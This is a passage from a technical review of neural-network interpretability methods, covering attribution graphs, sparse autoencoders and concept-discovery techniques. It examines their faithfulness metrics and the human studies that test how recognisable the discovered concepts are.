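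Freezing the attention patterns hides why the model attended to particular words. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to that word because it came after "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but did not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. To address this, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explained the attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and added these explanations to the graphs.

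The graphs also show only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when the model recognises a famous name. If the model wrongly treats a name as familiar and invents an answer, it does so partly because a feature is inactive, and the graph therefore omits that feature.

### From one prompt to many

An attribution graph can show how a model computed 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Lindsey and colleagues compare it to an "execution trace", a record of one run of a program. To get a global explanation, a researcher could look at the weights between features that are the same for every prompt. For a source s and a later target t, this weight is

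V = (sum of s's decoder directions in the layers between them) · (t's encoder direction)

Millions of features share a space with far fewer dimensions, so nearly every pair has some weight, including pairs that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this interference. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest weights led to unrelated features. They therefore adjusted each weight by how often the two features are active together:

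adjusted weight = V × (average of aₛaₜ) ÷ (average of aₜ)

where aₛ and aₜ are the activations. A pair that is never active together gets zero, and many more of the remaining connections made sense. But the adjustment can turn a tiny weight into one of the strongest just because two features often appear together. It also erases inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off is never active at the same time. Effects that pass through attention are missing altogether, because they change with the prompt.

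The weights were much easier to read within a narrow task. Among features active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, most connections were understandable. Features for answers ending in 5, for example, received input from "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8". The connections may also have practical uses. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports preliminary work in which a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour.

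Another obstacle is that one idea may appear as different features in different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", and no feature was active in all twelve, so they grouped related features by hand. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do the grouping, which saves labour but ignores where the features are in the network and how they influence each other.

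Researchers have also begun to combine graphs. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a fact fixed, varies the wording and drops features that move in different directions from one wording to the next. It then scores each remaining feature separately for recurring across wordings and for having a strong effect in any one of them. These two scores distinguish a rare, strong feature from a common, weak one, whereas the averages over ten images ranked both on a single scale.

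A model may not handle all prompts in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that averaging over a dataset assumes a single mechanism and so cannot reveal a second one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) instead finds the most important components for each prompt separately and keeps those that recur in at least a chosen percentage of prompts. This method uses larger parts of the network than transcoder features, and its result depends on the chosen percentage. If a model used one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest, a 60% threshold would remove every component that the two mechanisms did not share.

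## Do concept explanations describe what the model computes?

A network's activations contain much information that does not affect its output. Discovery methods look for recurring patterns in the activations, so they can return a concept that anyone would recognise but that does not affect the decision. For instance, the network in the coloured-bars test encoded colour perfectly without using it.

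The same thing happens in language models. Hoang (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, reports that SAE features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects on the output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) takes the words that each feature's direction most promotes and scores how well they match the text that activates the feature and, separately, how well they match what the model writes when someone turns the feature up. Features that scored well only on the first measure steered the model poorly, even when they looked relevant.

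Explanations based on supplied concepts can also miss much of what a model computes. A concept bottleneck model is a network trained to predict supplied concepts and then the label. On photographs of birds, *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) found that 41.6% of such a model's output effect passed through its active concepts, compared with 91.3% for a new design, although the two models recognised the concepts about equally well.

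### Insertion and deletion curves

Researchers usually test faithfulness by removing concepts one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest, and recording the class score or accuracy after each step. If the explanation is faithful, the resulting deletion curve should fall quickly. For an insertion curve, they start with no concepts and add them in the same order, so the curve should rise quickly. They summarise each curve by the area under it.

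Suppose three concepts contribute 6, 3 and 1 to a class score of 10:

| Order | Deletion curve | Area | Insertion curve | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 10, 4, 1, 0 | 10 | 0, 6, 9, 10 | 20 |
| Smallest first | 10, 9, 6, 0 | 20 | 0, 1, 4, 10 | 10 |

The curves test only the order in which an explanation ranks the concepts. An explanation that rated three concepts 100, 2 and 1 would get the same areas under the curves as one that rated them correctly, as long as both ranked them in the same order. A related measure, which Fel and colleagues call C-μFidelity, removes random sets of concepts and correlates the change in the output with the importance assigned to those sets, so it partly accounts for the size of the ratings.

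How to remove a concept is also open to dispute. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, note that painting a region grey or setting a coefficient to zero may not delete the whole concept, and may disturb others. The result can also be unlike anything the network processed in training, which makes the network's behaviour unpredictable. This objection is weaker at the last hidden layer, where zeroing a concept lowers the class score by exactly that concept's contribution.

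Broad concepts have an advantage in these tests. A single concept that covered the whole zebra would produce the steepest possible deletion curve but give the user no more information than an attribution map. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) therefore plot accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and treat a curve that drops once and then goes flat as a bad sign.

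### Good reconstruction can lose the decision

Methods such as *CRAFT* and SAEs choose concepts that rebuild the activations accurately, but the rebuilt activations may not lead to the same prediction. For example, a layer could have two independent directions and receive equal numbers of zebra and horse photographs. The value along the first direction tracks the amount of grass and has a variance of 19. The value along the second is +1 for every zebra and −1 for every horse, so its variance is 1. The zebra score is three times this second value.

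A dictionary that contains only the grass direction rebuilds 19/20, or 95%, of the variance, and its reference examples would clearly show grass. But the reconstruction always sets the second direction to its average of 0, so every photograph gets a zebra score of 0 and the network can no longer tell the animals apart. If the score were 30 times the second direction instead of three, the error in the zebra score would be ten times as large, but the reconstruction error would stay the same.

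*FACE* shows that this happens with real networks. It took photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly, rebuilt their activations from *CRAFT*'s concepts and ran the last layer on the rebuilt activations. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%.

To prevent this, *FACE* adds a term to the factorisation that *CRAFT* uses:

loss = ½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p ‖ q)

Here p is the set of class probabilities the network computes from the original activations, and q is the set it computes from the rebuilt activations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when p and q are identical and grows as they differ more. The constant λ sets how much weight the predictions get relative to the reconstruction.

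The table gives results for one ImageNet classifier. ICE is an older method that factorises the activations at each position and ranks concepts with TCAV. The deletion figure is the area above the curve, so higher is better in the last two columns.

| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| *CRAFT* | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
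| *FACE* | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

The method that reconstructed the activations most accurately was the worst at preserving the model's predictions. The improvement in KL divergence over *CRAFT* is small here but much larger on a second network (0.221 compared with 0.400).

Pinsker's inequality limits the total change in the class probabilities, the sum of |p − q|, to √(2 KL). At a KL divergence of 0.22 the limit is 0.66, which still allows up to a third of the probability to shift from some classes to others. Raising λ tightens the limit, but very large values made the deletion and insertion scores drop sharply on the two datasets with many classes. The experiments also used only correctly classified images, so they do not show whether the concepts explain the model's mistakes.

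The added term can change which concept is ranked highest. For a class of people with grey hair, *CRAFT*'s top concept was hair and *FACE*'s was facial features. Most people would find hair more convincing, but that isn't evidence of which concept the classifier uses.

### Completeness

Completeness measures how much of the model's output a set of concepts accounts for. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it through accuracy. They train a small network to rebuild the activations from the concept scores alone, pass the result through the rest of the model and calculate

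completeness = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (model's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

If the model is right 90% of the time, guessing is right 10% of the time, and predictions from the concepts are right 70% of the time, completeness is (70 − 10)/(90 − 10), or 0.75. In the zebra and horse example, completeness is 0.

Completeness is a property of a set of concepts, not of each concept in it. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time. Someone who knows about all the concepts but one can only guess the output, so completeness is 0 until the set includes every concept. Scores for single concepts work badly in such cases. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales (2026) instead erases combinations of concepts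 to find the smallest sets that matter to an outcome, both for one image and for collections of images on which the model behaves alike.

Vielhaben and colleagues' method, Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), gets completeness from the model's own weights, with no extra network to train. It clusters the activations at individual image positions and describes each cluster by several directions instead of one, so a concept is a whole subspace. Directions at right angles to every concept go into a residual. Any activations φ then split in exactly one way into a part φₗ for each concept and a part for the residual. If only linear steps follow the layer and w holds the weights for a class, the contribution of concept l to one image is

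rₗ = φₗ · w

The contributions of all the concepts and the residual add up to the class score, apart from a constant. For the class as a whole, MCD splits the weights in the same way and reports

η = 1 − ‖w⊥‖² ÷ ‖w‖²

where w⊥ is the part of the weights that lies in the residual. In one photograph of a police van, the concepts seemed to represent windows and livery, more livery, blue lights, a building and tyres. Together they reached an η of 0.5. All five counted in favour of "police van", and the residual, which covered mostly background, counted against it.

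When η is 0.5, the concepts can explain more or less than half of an individual image's score. Suppose the weights are (1, 1) and one concept covers the first direction. The concept supplies the whole score of 6 for an image with activations (6, 0), but only 1 of the 6 for an image with activations (1, 5). η is the same for both images because it doesn't depend on their activations.

MCD needed an average of 4.8 concepts to reach an η of 0.5, whereas PCA needed 146.7 single directions. But each MCD concept had about 44 dimensions, so MCD used roughly 210 dimensions in total, more than PCA. People also found MCD's concepts hard to tell apart. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, 2025), 41 participants were asked to match a highlighted region to one of five concepts. They were right 31% of the time with MCD and 70% of the time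 with HU-MCD, a variant that starts from segments resembling whole objects and parts.

The number of concepts a user needs also depends on the network. With five concepts for "beach wagon", η was 0.89 for one classifier and 0.49 for another with the same architecture but different training.

### Rebuilding the output from the explanation

Kumar and Ahuja test faithfulness more directly, by trying to calculate the model's output from what the explanation contains. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the score of class i as

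ŷᵢ = Σₖ αᵢₖ Pᵢₖ

where Pᵢₖ is how strongly concept k of that class is present in the image and αᵢₖ is its importance. They keep the formula this simple because it stands for the arithmetic that a reader has to do when going from a list of concepts to a prediction. SURF then compares the predicted and real outputs over all classes, both as raw scores and as probabilities. The probability error runs from 0, for identical outputs, to 1.

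To test the SURF measure, Kumar and Ahuja built three explanations whose quality they knew in advance. The perfect one copied the weights of the classifier's last layer, the second kept the same directions but had random importances, and the third was entirely random. SURF's probability errors for the three were 0, 0.862 and 0.883. The measure published with ICE ignores importances, so it gave the second explanation a perfect score. The measure from Yeh and colleagues trains a network with a million parameters to reconstruct what the explanation leaves out, and it recovered the model's label for 9% of images from the perfect explanation and 98% from the random one. SURF was certain to give the perfect explanation a perfect score because its formula has the same form as the last layer, so the test is stronger evidence against the other measures than for SURF.

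Kumar and Ahuja compared seven methods on a classifier that recognizes 101 kinds of object, allowing five concepts per class. The methods included Yeh and colleagues' ConceptSHAP and CDISCO, which finds directions using a technique related to PCA and ranks them by gradients.

| Method | Error in class scores | Error in probabilities | Same top label as the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
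| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| *CRAFT* | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| Entirely random explanation | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the methods is faithful. Even the sparse autoencoder (SAE) put about a fifth of the probability on the wrong classes, and its error on an older network was 0.567. For a model that estimates age from a photograph, the outputs rebuilt from the SAE were off by 3.7 years on average.

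On both error measures, *CRAFT* did about as badly as random numbers, yet it recovered the model's label nine times out of ten. Part of the error probably comes from SURF multiplying by *CRAFT*'s Sobol indices as if they were weights, which can put the rebuilt scores on the wrong scale. Scale can't explain all of the error, because the rank correlation between the rebuilt and real scores, which ignores scale, was only 0.07 for *CRAFT* and 0.37 for the SAE.

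Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the failure to class-specific concepts. Most of the methods learn zebra concepts from zebra photographs. Those concepts describe a photograph of a piano badly, but SURF requires a zebra score for that photograph too. This may not matter to someone who only wants to know why a zebra was labelled "zebra", but it should matter to someone asking why the model preferred one class to another.

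Adding more concepts did not reliably improve the explanations. *CRAFT*, ICE, ConceptSHAP and CDISCO barely improved or got worse on at least one measure, and the SAE improved and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off. SURF applies only to the last layer, so it cannot be used to check explanations of earlier layers. Attribution graphs have a separate problem with errors in the replacement model.

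### Testing the ranking and the contributions separately

A method can rank concepts well for a class and still misdescribe single images. In the earlier ten-image example, A contributed 8 to one image and B contributed 1 to all ten, so the average score was 1.8. Deleting B first lowers the average to 0.8, while deleting A first lowers it only to 1.0. A deletion test averaged over the class would therefore give a higher score to the ranking that puts B on top, although B supplies only a ninth of the first image's score. A method can also describe each image's contributions exactly and still rank concepts poorly for the class, because the local contributions do not determine the class ranking.

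Published tests rarely evaluate global and local explanations separately. For MCD and HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues deleted concepts in order of their relevance to each image. ACE has no scores for single images, so they deleted its concepts in order of their class-wide TCAV scores. ACE did worse, but either its concepts or its lack of a local ranking could be the reason. SURF combines one set of importances per class with concept strengths for each image, so a high error could come from either.

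One could separate the two by running the deletion test twice on the same new images, once in each image's own order and once in a single order for the class. The class summary is least reliable for the images with the largest gap between the curves.

### What a short list leaves out

A user who sees only the top five concepts does not see the lower-ranked concepts or the residual. The user can look up the lower-ranked concepts, but the residual has no name or reference examples, so nobody can show it to the user in a meaningful way.

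MCD shows how much can depend on the residual. Its contributions add up exactly to the class score when the residual is included. When Kumar and Ahuja set the residual to zero, because a user would not see it, the probability error was 0.426, as listed in the table. Deletion tests can hide the same gap if they exclude regions that match the residual, as Vielhaben and colleagues and Grobrügge and colleagues did.

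Whether the missing part matters depends on how close the decision was. Suppose a photograph gets these scores:

| | Zebra | Horse |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts shown | 9 | 10 |
| Everything else | 3 | 1 |
| Class score | 12 | 11 |

The concepts shown account for three quarters of the zebra score, but on their own they contribute more to "horse" than to "zebra", so the unexplained part determined the label. An interface could show this by listing "everything else" as an item with its own contribution to each of the two leading classes.

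### Approximate explanations as leads

Defenders of these methods reply that an incomplete summary can still help an investigator decide where to look. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this case for SAEs, while accepting that SAEs have done poorly in large evaluations. Over 113 text-classification tasks, classifiers that used SAE features did not beat classifiers that used the model's activations directly, and prompting a language model steered it better than its SAE features did. But they argue that in all these tasks somebody had already named the concept, and that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for, such as when a researcher wants to find out what makes people click on a headline.

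That argument works well for headlines because the check doesn't depend on the SAE. Once the SAE has suggested a concept such as "surprise", anyone can compare clicks on headlines with and without it. A claim about a model needs a similar check on the original model. Fel and colleagues' concepts suggested that a classifier had called an orange a lemon because of its peel. Somebody could test this by smoothing the peel in the photograph. If the label changes, it no longer matters that the concepts were only approximate.

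The defence is weaker when the explanation leaves something out. An investigator who follows a false lead loses some time before a test exposes it, but has nothing to test when a concept is missing. With the dictionary that rebuilt 95% of the variance, a user would investigate grass, find that removing it changed nothing, and have no other concept to try. An auditor can therefore use an approximate explanation to find a fault, but the absence of a watermark from a classifier's top concepts does not show that the classifier ignores watermarks.

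## Can people recognise and name discovered concepts?

A concept can be faithful to the model and still explain nothing to a person who cannot tell what its reference examples have in common. Researchers test for this in several ways, which differ in difficulty and in how well someone could score by guessing.

| Test | What people do | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder | Pick the one image that does not belong with the others | 17% with six images, 20% with five |
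| Matching | Assign a highlighted region to one of several concepts | 20% with five concepts |
| Naming | Write a word or two, or choose a label from a list | Unknown for free naming, 25% with four options |
| Rating | Score how clear or consistent a concept looks, usually from 1 to 5 | None, so a study needs meaningless examples or a rival method for comparison |

### Picking out the intruder

Ghorbani and colleagues gave 30 people sets of six images and asked which image was conceptually different from the rest. Fifteen sets used concepts that ACE had discovered, and another 15 used hand-labelled concepts from Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked more than a thousand objects, parts, colours and textures. Participants chose the correct image 99% of the time for the discovered concepts and 97% of the time for the hand-labelled ones. Both scores were nearly perfect, so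 the two-point difference means little, and the test was too easy to distinguish good concepts from very good ones.

The intruders may have been easy to spot because of where they came from, which Ghorbani and colleagues do not say. If the other five images show striped hide, a tyre from a police van would stand out, while a patch of mane from another zebra photograph would be harder to spot because it shares their colours and lighting. The tyre would also stand out if the five images were a jumble of hide, mane and hoof, because all five would still come from zebras. An intruder from another class can therefore make an incoherent concept look coherent.

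In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues used the harder version, in which each set had five crops from one class and the intruder came from a different concept of that class. The 36 machine-learning experts found the intruder 70% of the time and the 37 lay people 61% of the time. If participants guessed at random among the five crops whenever they could not see the intruder, lay people found it without guessing in about half of the sets and experts in a little under two thirds.

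These results don't show that ACE's concepts are clearer than *CRAFT*'s. The studies also used different networks, and *CRAFT* shows crops where ACE shows segments. When the intruder comes from the same class, a low score can mean either that the concept is incoherent or that two coherent concepts overlap. For example, ACE once returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three separate concepts. Each is coherent, but people could easily miss a calm patch among wavy ones.

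Fel and colleagues repeated the test with *CRAFT*'s narrower sub-concepts. Accuracy rose to 75% for the experts and 67% for the lay people, but only the lay people's improvement was statistically significant, and only narrowly (p = 0.043, against 0.18 for the experts). In a further test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a concept and one of its sub-concepts, and chose which of the two it fitted better. About three quarters of the answers from both experts and lay people favoured the sub-concept, compared with the half expected from guessing. The evidence for this result is much stronger, but the result is less surprising, because a crop of a mane will usually fit better with other manes than with a mixture of manes and flanks, whether or not anyone can say how the network uses manes.

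### Matching a region to a concept

A user reading a local explanation must match a highlighted region in one photograph to a concept they know from the summary of the class. Grobrügge and colleagues tested this with the 41 participants in their comparison of HU-MCD and MCD, and also included ACE. Each participant judged 15 examples across the three methods, with the five candidate concepts drawn at random from the ten most influential for the class. Participants also marked which candidates they found recognisable and described those in one or two words.

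In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) ran almost the same test with 58 people. Both studies compared descriptions by converting the words into vectors and measuring their cosine similarity, so that "face" and "head" count as close. Ideally, people give similar names to the same concept and dissimilar names to different concepts.

| Study and method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognisable | Similarity of names for the same concept | Similarity of names for different concepts |
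|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grobrügge and colleagues: HU-MCD | 70% | 67% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues: ACE | 43% | 46% | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| Grobrügge and colleagues: MCD | 31% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| Elisha and colleagues: ConEx | 72% | 70% | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Elisha and colleagues: ACE | 58% | 50% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Elisha and colleagues: MCD | 34% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.39 |

People scored 99% on ACE's original intruder test, but 43% and 58% with ACE's concepts here. The tasks differ, but the drop fits the suspicion that the original intruders were easy to spot. When all the candidates come from one class, people often confuse ACE's concepts with each other.

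Participants found half or more of MCD's concepts recognisable, yet they matched regions to them only a little better than chance. Grobrügge and colleagues found that MCD's concepts for a class were very similar, so people could recognise each one but could not tell them apart. When they counted only concepts that a participant had given a unique description, MCD's share of recognisable concepts fell from 50% to 38%, while HU-MCD's fell from 67% to 61%.

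Grobrügge and colleagues excluded participants whose accuracy was below 20%, which raises the averages. Participants in both studies could also pick up to three candidates, or none. Picking three at random would include the right one 60% of the time, so 20% is the chance level only for single picks. ACE's scores also differ by 15 points between the two studies, although both explained the same type of network with nearly the same questionnaire. The two-point difference between HU-MCD and ConEx therefore does not show which is better.

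HU-MCD and ConEx also get their concepts in different ways. HU-MCD discovers its concepts by clustering segments by the network's activations, although the segments come from a tool trained on outlines drawn by people. ConEx starts with visual attributes that GPT-4o, a language model, lists for each class, such as "red shoulder patches" for the red-winged blackbird. A second model searches the photographs for each attribute, and ConEx keeps the attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and cover enough of the object. It then looks for a matching direction in the classifier's activations. Elisha and colleagues call this automatic discovery, and no person has to label anything. But the meaning is chosen before the direction is found, as with supplied concepts, so ConEx's 72% is not evidence about concepts that an algorithm finds in a network.

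### Naming a concept

People can agree that some images belong together without agreeing on why. In ACE's second experiment, 30 people chose between four segments of one concept and four random segments from the same class. They chose the concept 95.6% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. They then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% used one of the two most common words.

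For one set of images, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". Both descriptions fit the pictures, but they lead to different expectations, because a classifier that looks for faces should ignore a person seen from behind. Ghorbani and colleagues take the 56% agreement on names as a sign that the concepts have consistent meanings. It could equally be a sign that the meanings are inconsistent, since about four people in ten would describe the explanation differently from the majority. The same figure for hand-labelled concepts would settle the question, but the naming task did not include any. Participants also saw the whole photograph each segment came from, which may have suggested names that the segment alone would not.

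Another approach is to have software name the concepts and compare its names with people's. Wittenmayer and colleagues did this for *CFM*, which discovers concepts with a sparse autoencoder and gives each one the closest name from a large vocabulary. Paid online workers saw the five images that activated a concept most strongly, with the active regions marked, and wrote a label of one or two words. The study covered 908 concepts, plus 92 random controls that mixed images and regions from unrelated concepts. People's labels were closer in meaning to *CFM*'s names than to names drawn at random from the same set, and the difference was far too large to be chance.

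But a random name is easy to beat. If the concept is a leatherback turtle, "animal", "beach" and "turtle shell" would probably all beat "skyscraper". Wittenmayer and colleagues say the naming could be improved, especially for fine-grained concepts. They also excluded workers who answered "NA" to almost every question. Most of those workers were probably not trying, but "NA" is also the honest answer when a concept has no name.

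Benou and Riklin Raviv more directly compare two ways of naming discovered concepts with labels from the Broden vocabulary. An existing method, CLIP-Dissect, compares a concept's activity with descriptions of whole images, so it may label a concept for number plates "car". Their own method makes the comparison patch by patch. For 15 patch concepts on which the two methods disagreed, 32 participants chose between the two labels, a random label and "none of the above". They preferred the patch-based labels. The result does not show how often either method is right, because the test left out every concept on which they agreed.

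The same participants also judged the links that the Local-Global SAE learns between patch concepts and whole-image concepts. They saw the name of an image concept and a highlighted region, and answered yes or no to whether the region was a valid part of the concept. Participants approved of the learned links more often than links based on co-occurrence, and approval varied less from link to link. The survey covered only ten links of each kind, and the image concepts all came from the quarter most closely tied to a single class, which are presumably the easiest to name. People might be unsure what they were being asked if both linked concepts were vaguer. The survey also didn't include random links, which would have shown how readily people say yes.

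### Rating how clear a concept looks

Ratings are quick to collect and can capture concepts that look clear but have no obvious name. In their study of FaCT, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues told participants that such a concept could still earn a high score. The 38 volunteers rated 200 discovered concepts, half from an early layer and half from a late one, on a scale from 1 to 5. For comparison, they also rated 60 single channels from a similar network without a sparse autoencoder. Each concept was shown as the ten images that activated it most. Participants found FaCT's concepts much clearer than the channels at both depths.

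Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tested whether local maps help people understand a concept. They made two versions of every FaCT concept, one with the images alone and one that added a map of the pixels behind the concept's activation in each image. Nobody saw both versions of the same concept. For concepts rated 2.5 or lower without maps, adding maps raised the ratings by about half a point in the early layer and by less in the late one. The biggest gains were for simple patterns, with ratings rising 2.5 points for a concept for upward-facing curves and 3 points for one for image backgrounds. This makes sense because ten photographs that share a curve usually share nothing else, so a viewer has no reason to notice the curve without a map.

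Part of the half-point gain is probably an artefact of selecting concepts that scored low without maps. The volunteers were split into ten groups, so only about four people rated each version of a concept. Suppose a concept deserves a 3, but the four people who saw it without maps happened to give it an average of 2.5. Four other people would tend to score it closer to 3, so the selected concepts would improve on average even if the maps had no effect. This should happen in both layers, so the larger gain in the early layer suggests that the maps did help, unless the early ratings were noisier. Comparing the two versions over all 200 concepts would avoid the problem.

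A map can also lower a rating, sometimes rightly. For example, the instructions included a set of images that all contained something black. Black seemed to be the concept until the maps showed that only some of the black areas had activated the concept.

*CFM* collected ratings on a larger scale, from five workers for each of the same 908 concepts and 92 random controls. Workers rated more than half of the concepts as mostly or completely consistent, and over 80% of the ratings were "somewhat consistent" or better. Concepts active in fewer images scored slightly higher, as expected, because broad concepts cover more varied pictures. Wittenmayer and colleagues dropped everyone who had given any random control a score above 3, which left 152 people. This filter removes careless workers, but also careful ones who spotted an accidental pattern in a random set. It also keeps the controls' scores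 at 3 or below, so they can no longer show how high people rate images that have nothing in common.

### What goes wrong with supplied concepts

Supplied concepts come with names, but Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) found in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that the names bring problems of their own. Methods that use supplied concepts need a probe dataset, which is a set of images labelled with concepts. The user runs these images through the model to see how its behaviour matches the labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier twice, once with ADE20k as the probe dataset and once with Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden.

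The explanations from the two datasets had little in common. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for an indoor hockey arena included a grandstand, a goal and an ice rink. With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". "Dog" was also important for cornfields with Pascal. A second method, which labels individual neurons, gave 60 of 123 neurons very different labels depending on the dataset. It labelled one neuron "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. For TCAV, the researchers used each dataset to build vectors for 32 concepts that could be learned reasonably well from both. On average, the two vectors for a concept had a cosine similarity below 0.1, so they were almost at right angles.

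The model had not changed, so the differences must come from the images. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a probe dataset that resembles the model's training data. Discovering concepts does not require labelled images, but naming them with software can make the explanation depend on a labelled dataset again. The Local-Global SAE takes its labels from Broden's vocabulary, so a concept whose correct name is missing from it will get the nearest wrong one.

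The second finding is that concepts are often harder for a network to learn than the classes they are used to explain. Explaining "bedroom" by "bed" suggests that the network first detects a bed and then infers the room, in which case beds should be easier to detect than bedrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained simple linear models to predict each concept from a standard network's features. They scored the models with a version of average precision, which is higher when images that contain the concept are ranked above those that do not, adjusted to make rare and common concepts comparable. The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a well-known dataset of birds, the gap was even wider, at 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. They also examined the five concepts that one method ranked highest for each of ten scene classes. Every class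 had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", all five were harder, including the toilet, the shower and the bathtub.

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn, and they call this a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That seems too strong, because a network could combine poor detectors for beds, lamps and curtains into a good detector for bedrooms. Each concept would be harder to learn than the class, but the network would still be using all of them. The result does rule out the idea that the network reliably recognises the named objects and then adds them up.

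Explanations built from supplied concepts may use hundreds or thousands of them, and one for "bedroom" in a paper by Ramaswamy and colleagues adds up 37. The researchers recruited 125 people online and varied the number of concepts. Participants correctly recognised 71.7% of the concepts in an image when there were eight to consider, but only 56.8% when there were 32. Most wanted no more than 32. These concepts already had plain English names, so participants only had to find them in the picture. People using discovered concepts must also work out what each one means, so the practical limit may be lower for them, though the researchers didn't test this.

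Participants also tried to predict the model's output. They were right 64.8% of the time with eight-concept explanations and 60.0% with example-image explanations. Individual scores varied so widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 30 points, that Ramaswamy and colleagues saw little or no advantage for concepts.

### A shared name can still be wrong

A discovered concept can pass every test even if the network doesn't respond to what people see in it. If participants spot the intruder, match new regions to the concept, rate it 5 and all call it "stripes", they have shown that the reference examples have something obvious in common. But they saw only the pictures, which may also share high contrast or short hair, and the network may be responding to one of those instead.

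The choice of reference examples adds to the risk. These studies mostly show the five or ten images where a concept is most active or, in ACE's case, the segments closest to the centre of a cluster. A texture channel that Achtibat and colleagues studied in VGG-16 was most active in pictures of vehicles, so participants would probably have called it "vehicles" with high confidence.

Researchers can test a concept's name by using it to predict when the concept will be active. If a concept stands for stripes, it should be active for a striped sofa and inactive when the stripes on a zebra are blurred. If it stays active after the blurring, the name is wrong, however many people chose it. Even if the name is correct, the class score may not depend on the concept.

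High recognition scores may also reflect how much human knowledge went into the concepts. The two methods that did best at matching were HU-MCD, whose segments follow the kind of outlines people draw, and ConEx, whose concepts began as words. People would find "red shoulder patches" easy to recognise even if the classifier never used a blackbird's shoulders to identify it. So the scores cannot show that these methods describe the network better than ACE or MCD do.

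The opposite mistake is to discard concepts that people cannot recognise. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that some of ACE's incoherent clusters may exist because things the network represents as similar do not look similar to people. None of those clusters ranked among the five most important concepts for any of their 100 classes, which is reassuring for that network but may not hold for others. Hiding unclear concepts makes a tool more pleasant to use, but it may also hide part of the reason for a prediction. It would be safer to list each one as "unnamed", next to its contribution to the score.

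## Do automatic quality scores agree with human judgement?

People can check the names of a few hundred concepts, but a large SAE has millions of features, so researchers rely on automatic scores.

### Reconstruction error and sparsity

The oldest scores for an SAE are reconstruction error and sparsity, which its training balances. Researchers often report the first as explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and the second as the average number of features active at once. Neither score depends on human judgement or on the example images and passages that a person would look at to interpret a feature.

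An SAE can rebuild activations accurately from only a few features and still miss most of the true features, especially the rare ones. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They invented 3,200 feature directions in a space of 100 dimensions, built each data point from about 20 of them, and trained four kinds of SAE with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, all four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features and the TopK SAE recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones.

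### How a language model scores a feature

The automated interpretability score takes meaning into account by giving a language model a task that a person could do. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a typical version in *C²R* to evaluate a new way of training SAEs. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature and marked the active words. A language model then described, in at most 30 words, what the passages had in common. For one feature, the passages included a "round" bowl, "circular" craters and a "cylindrical" tube, and the description was "words describing round or circular shapes".

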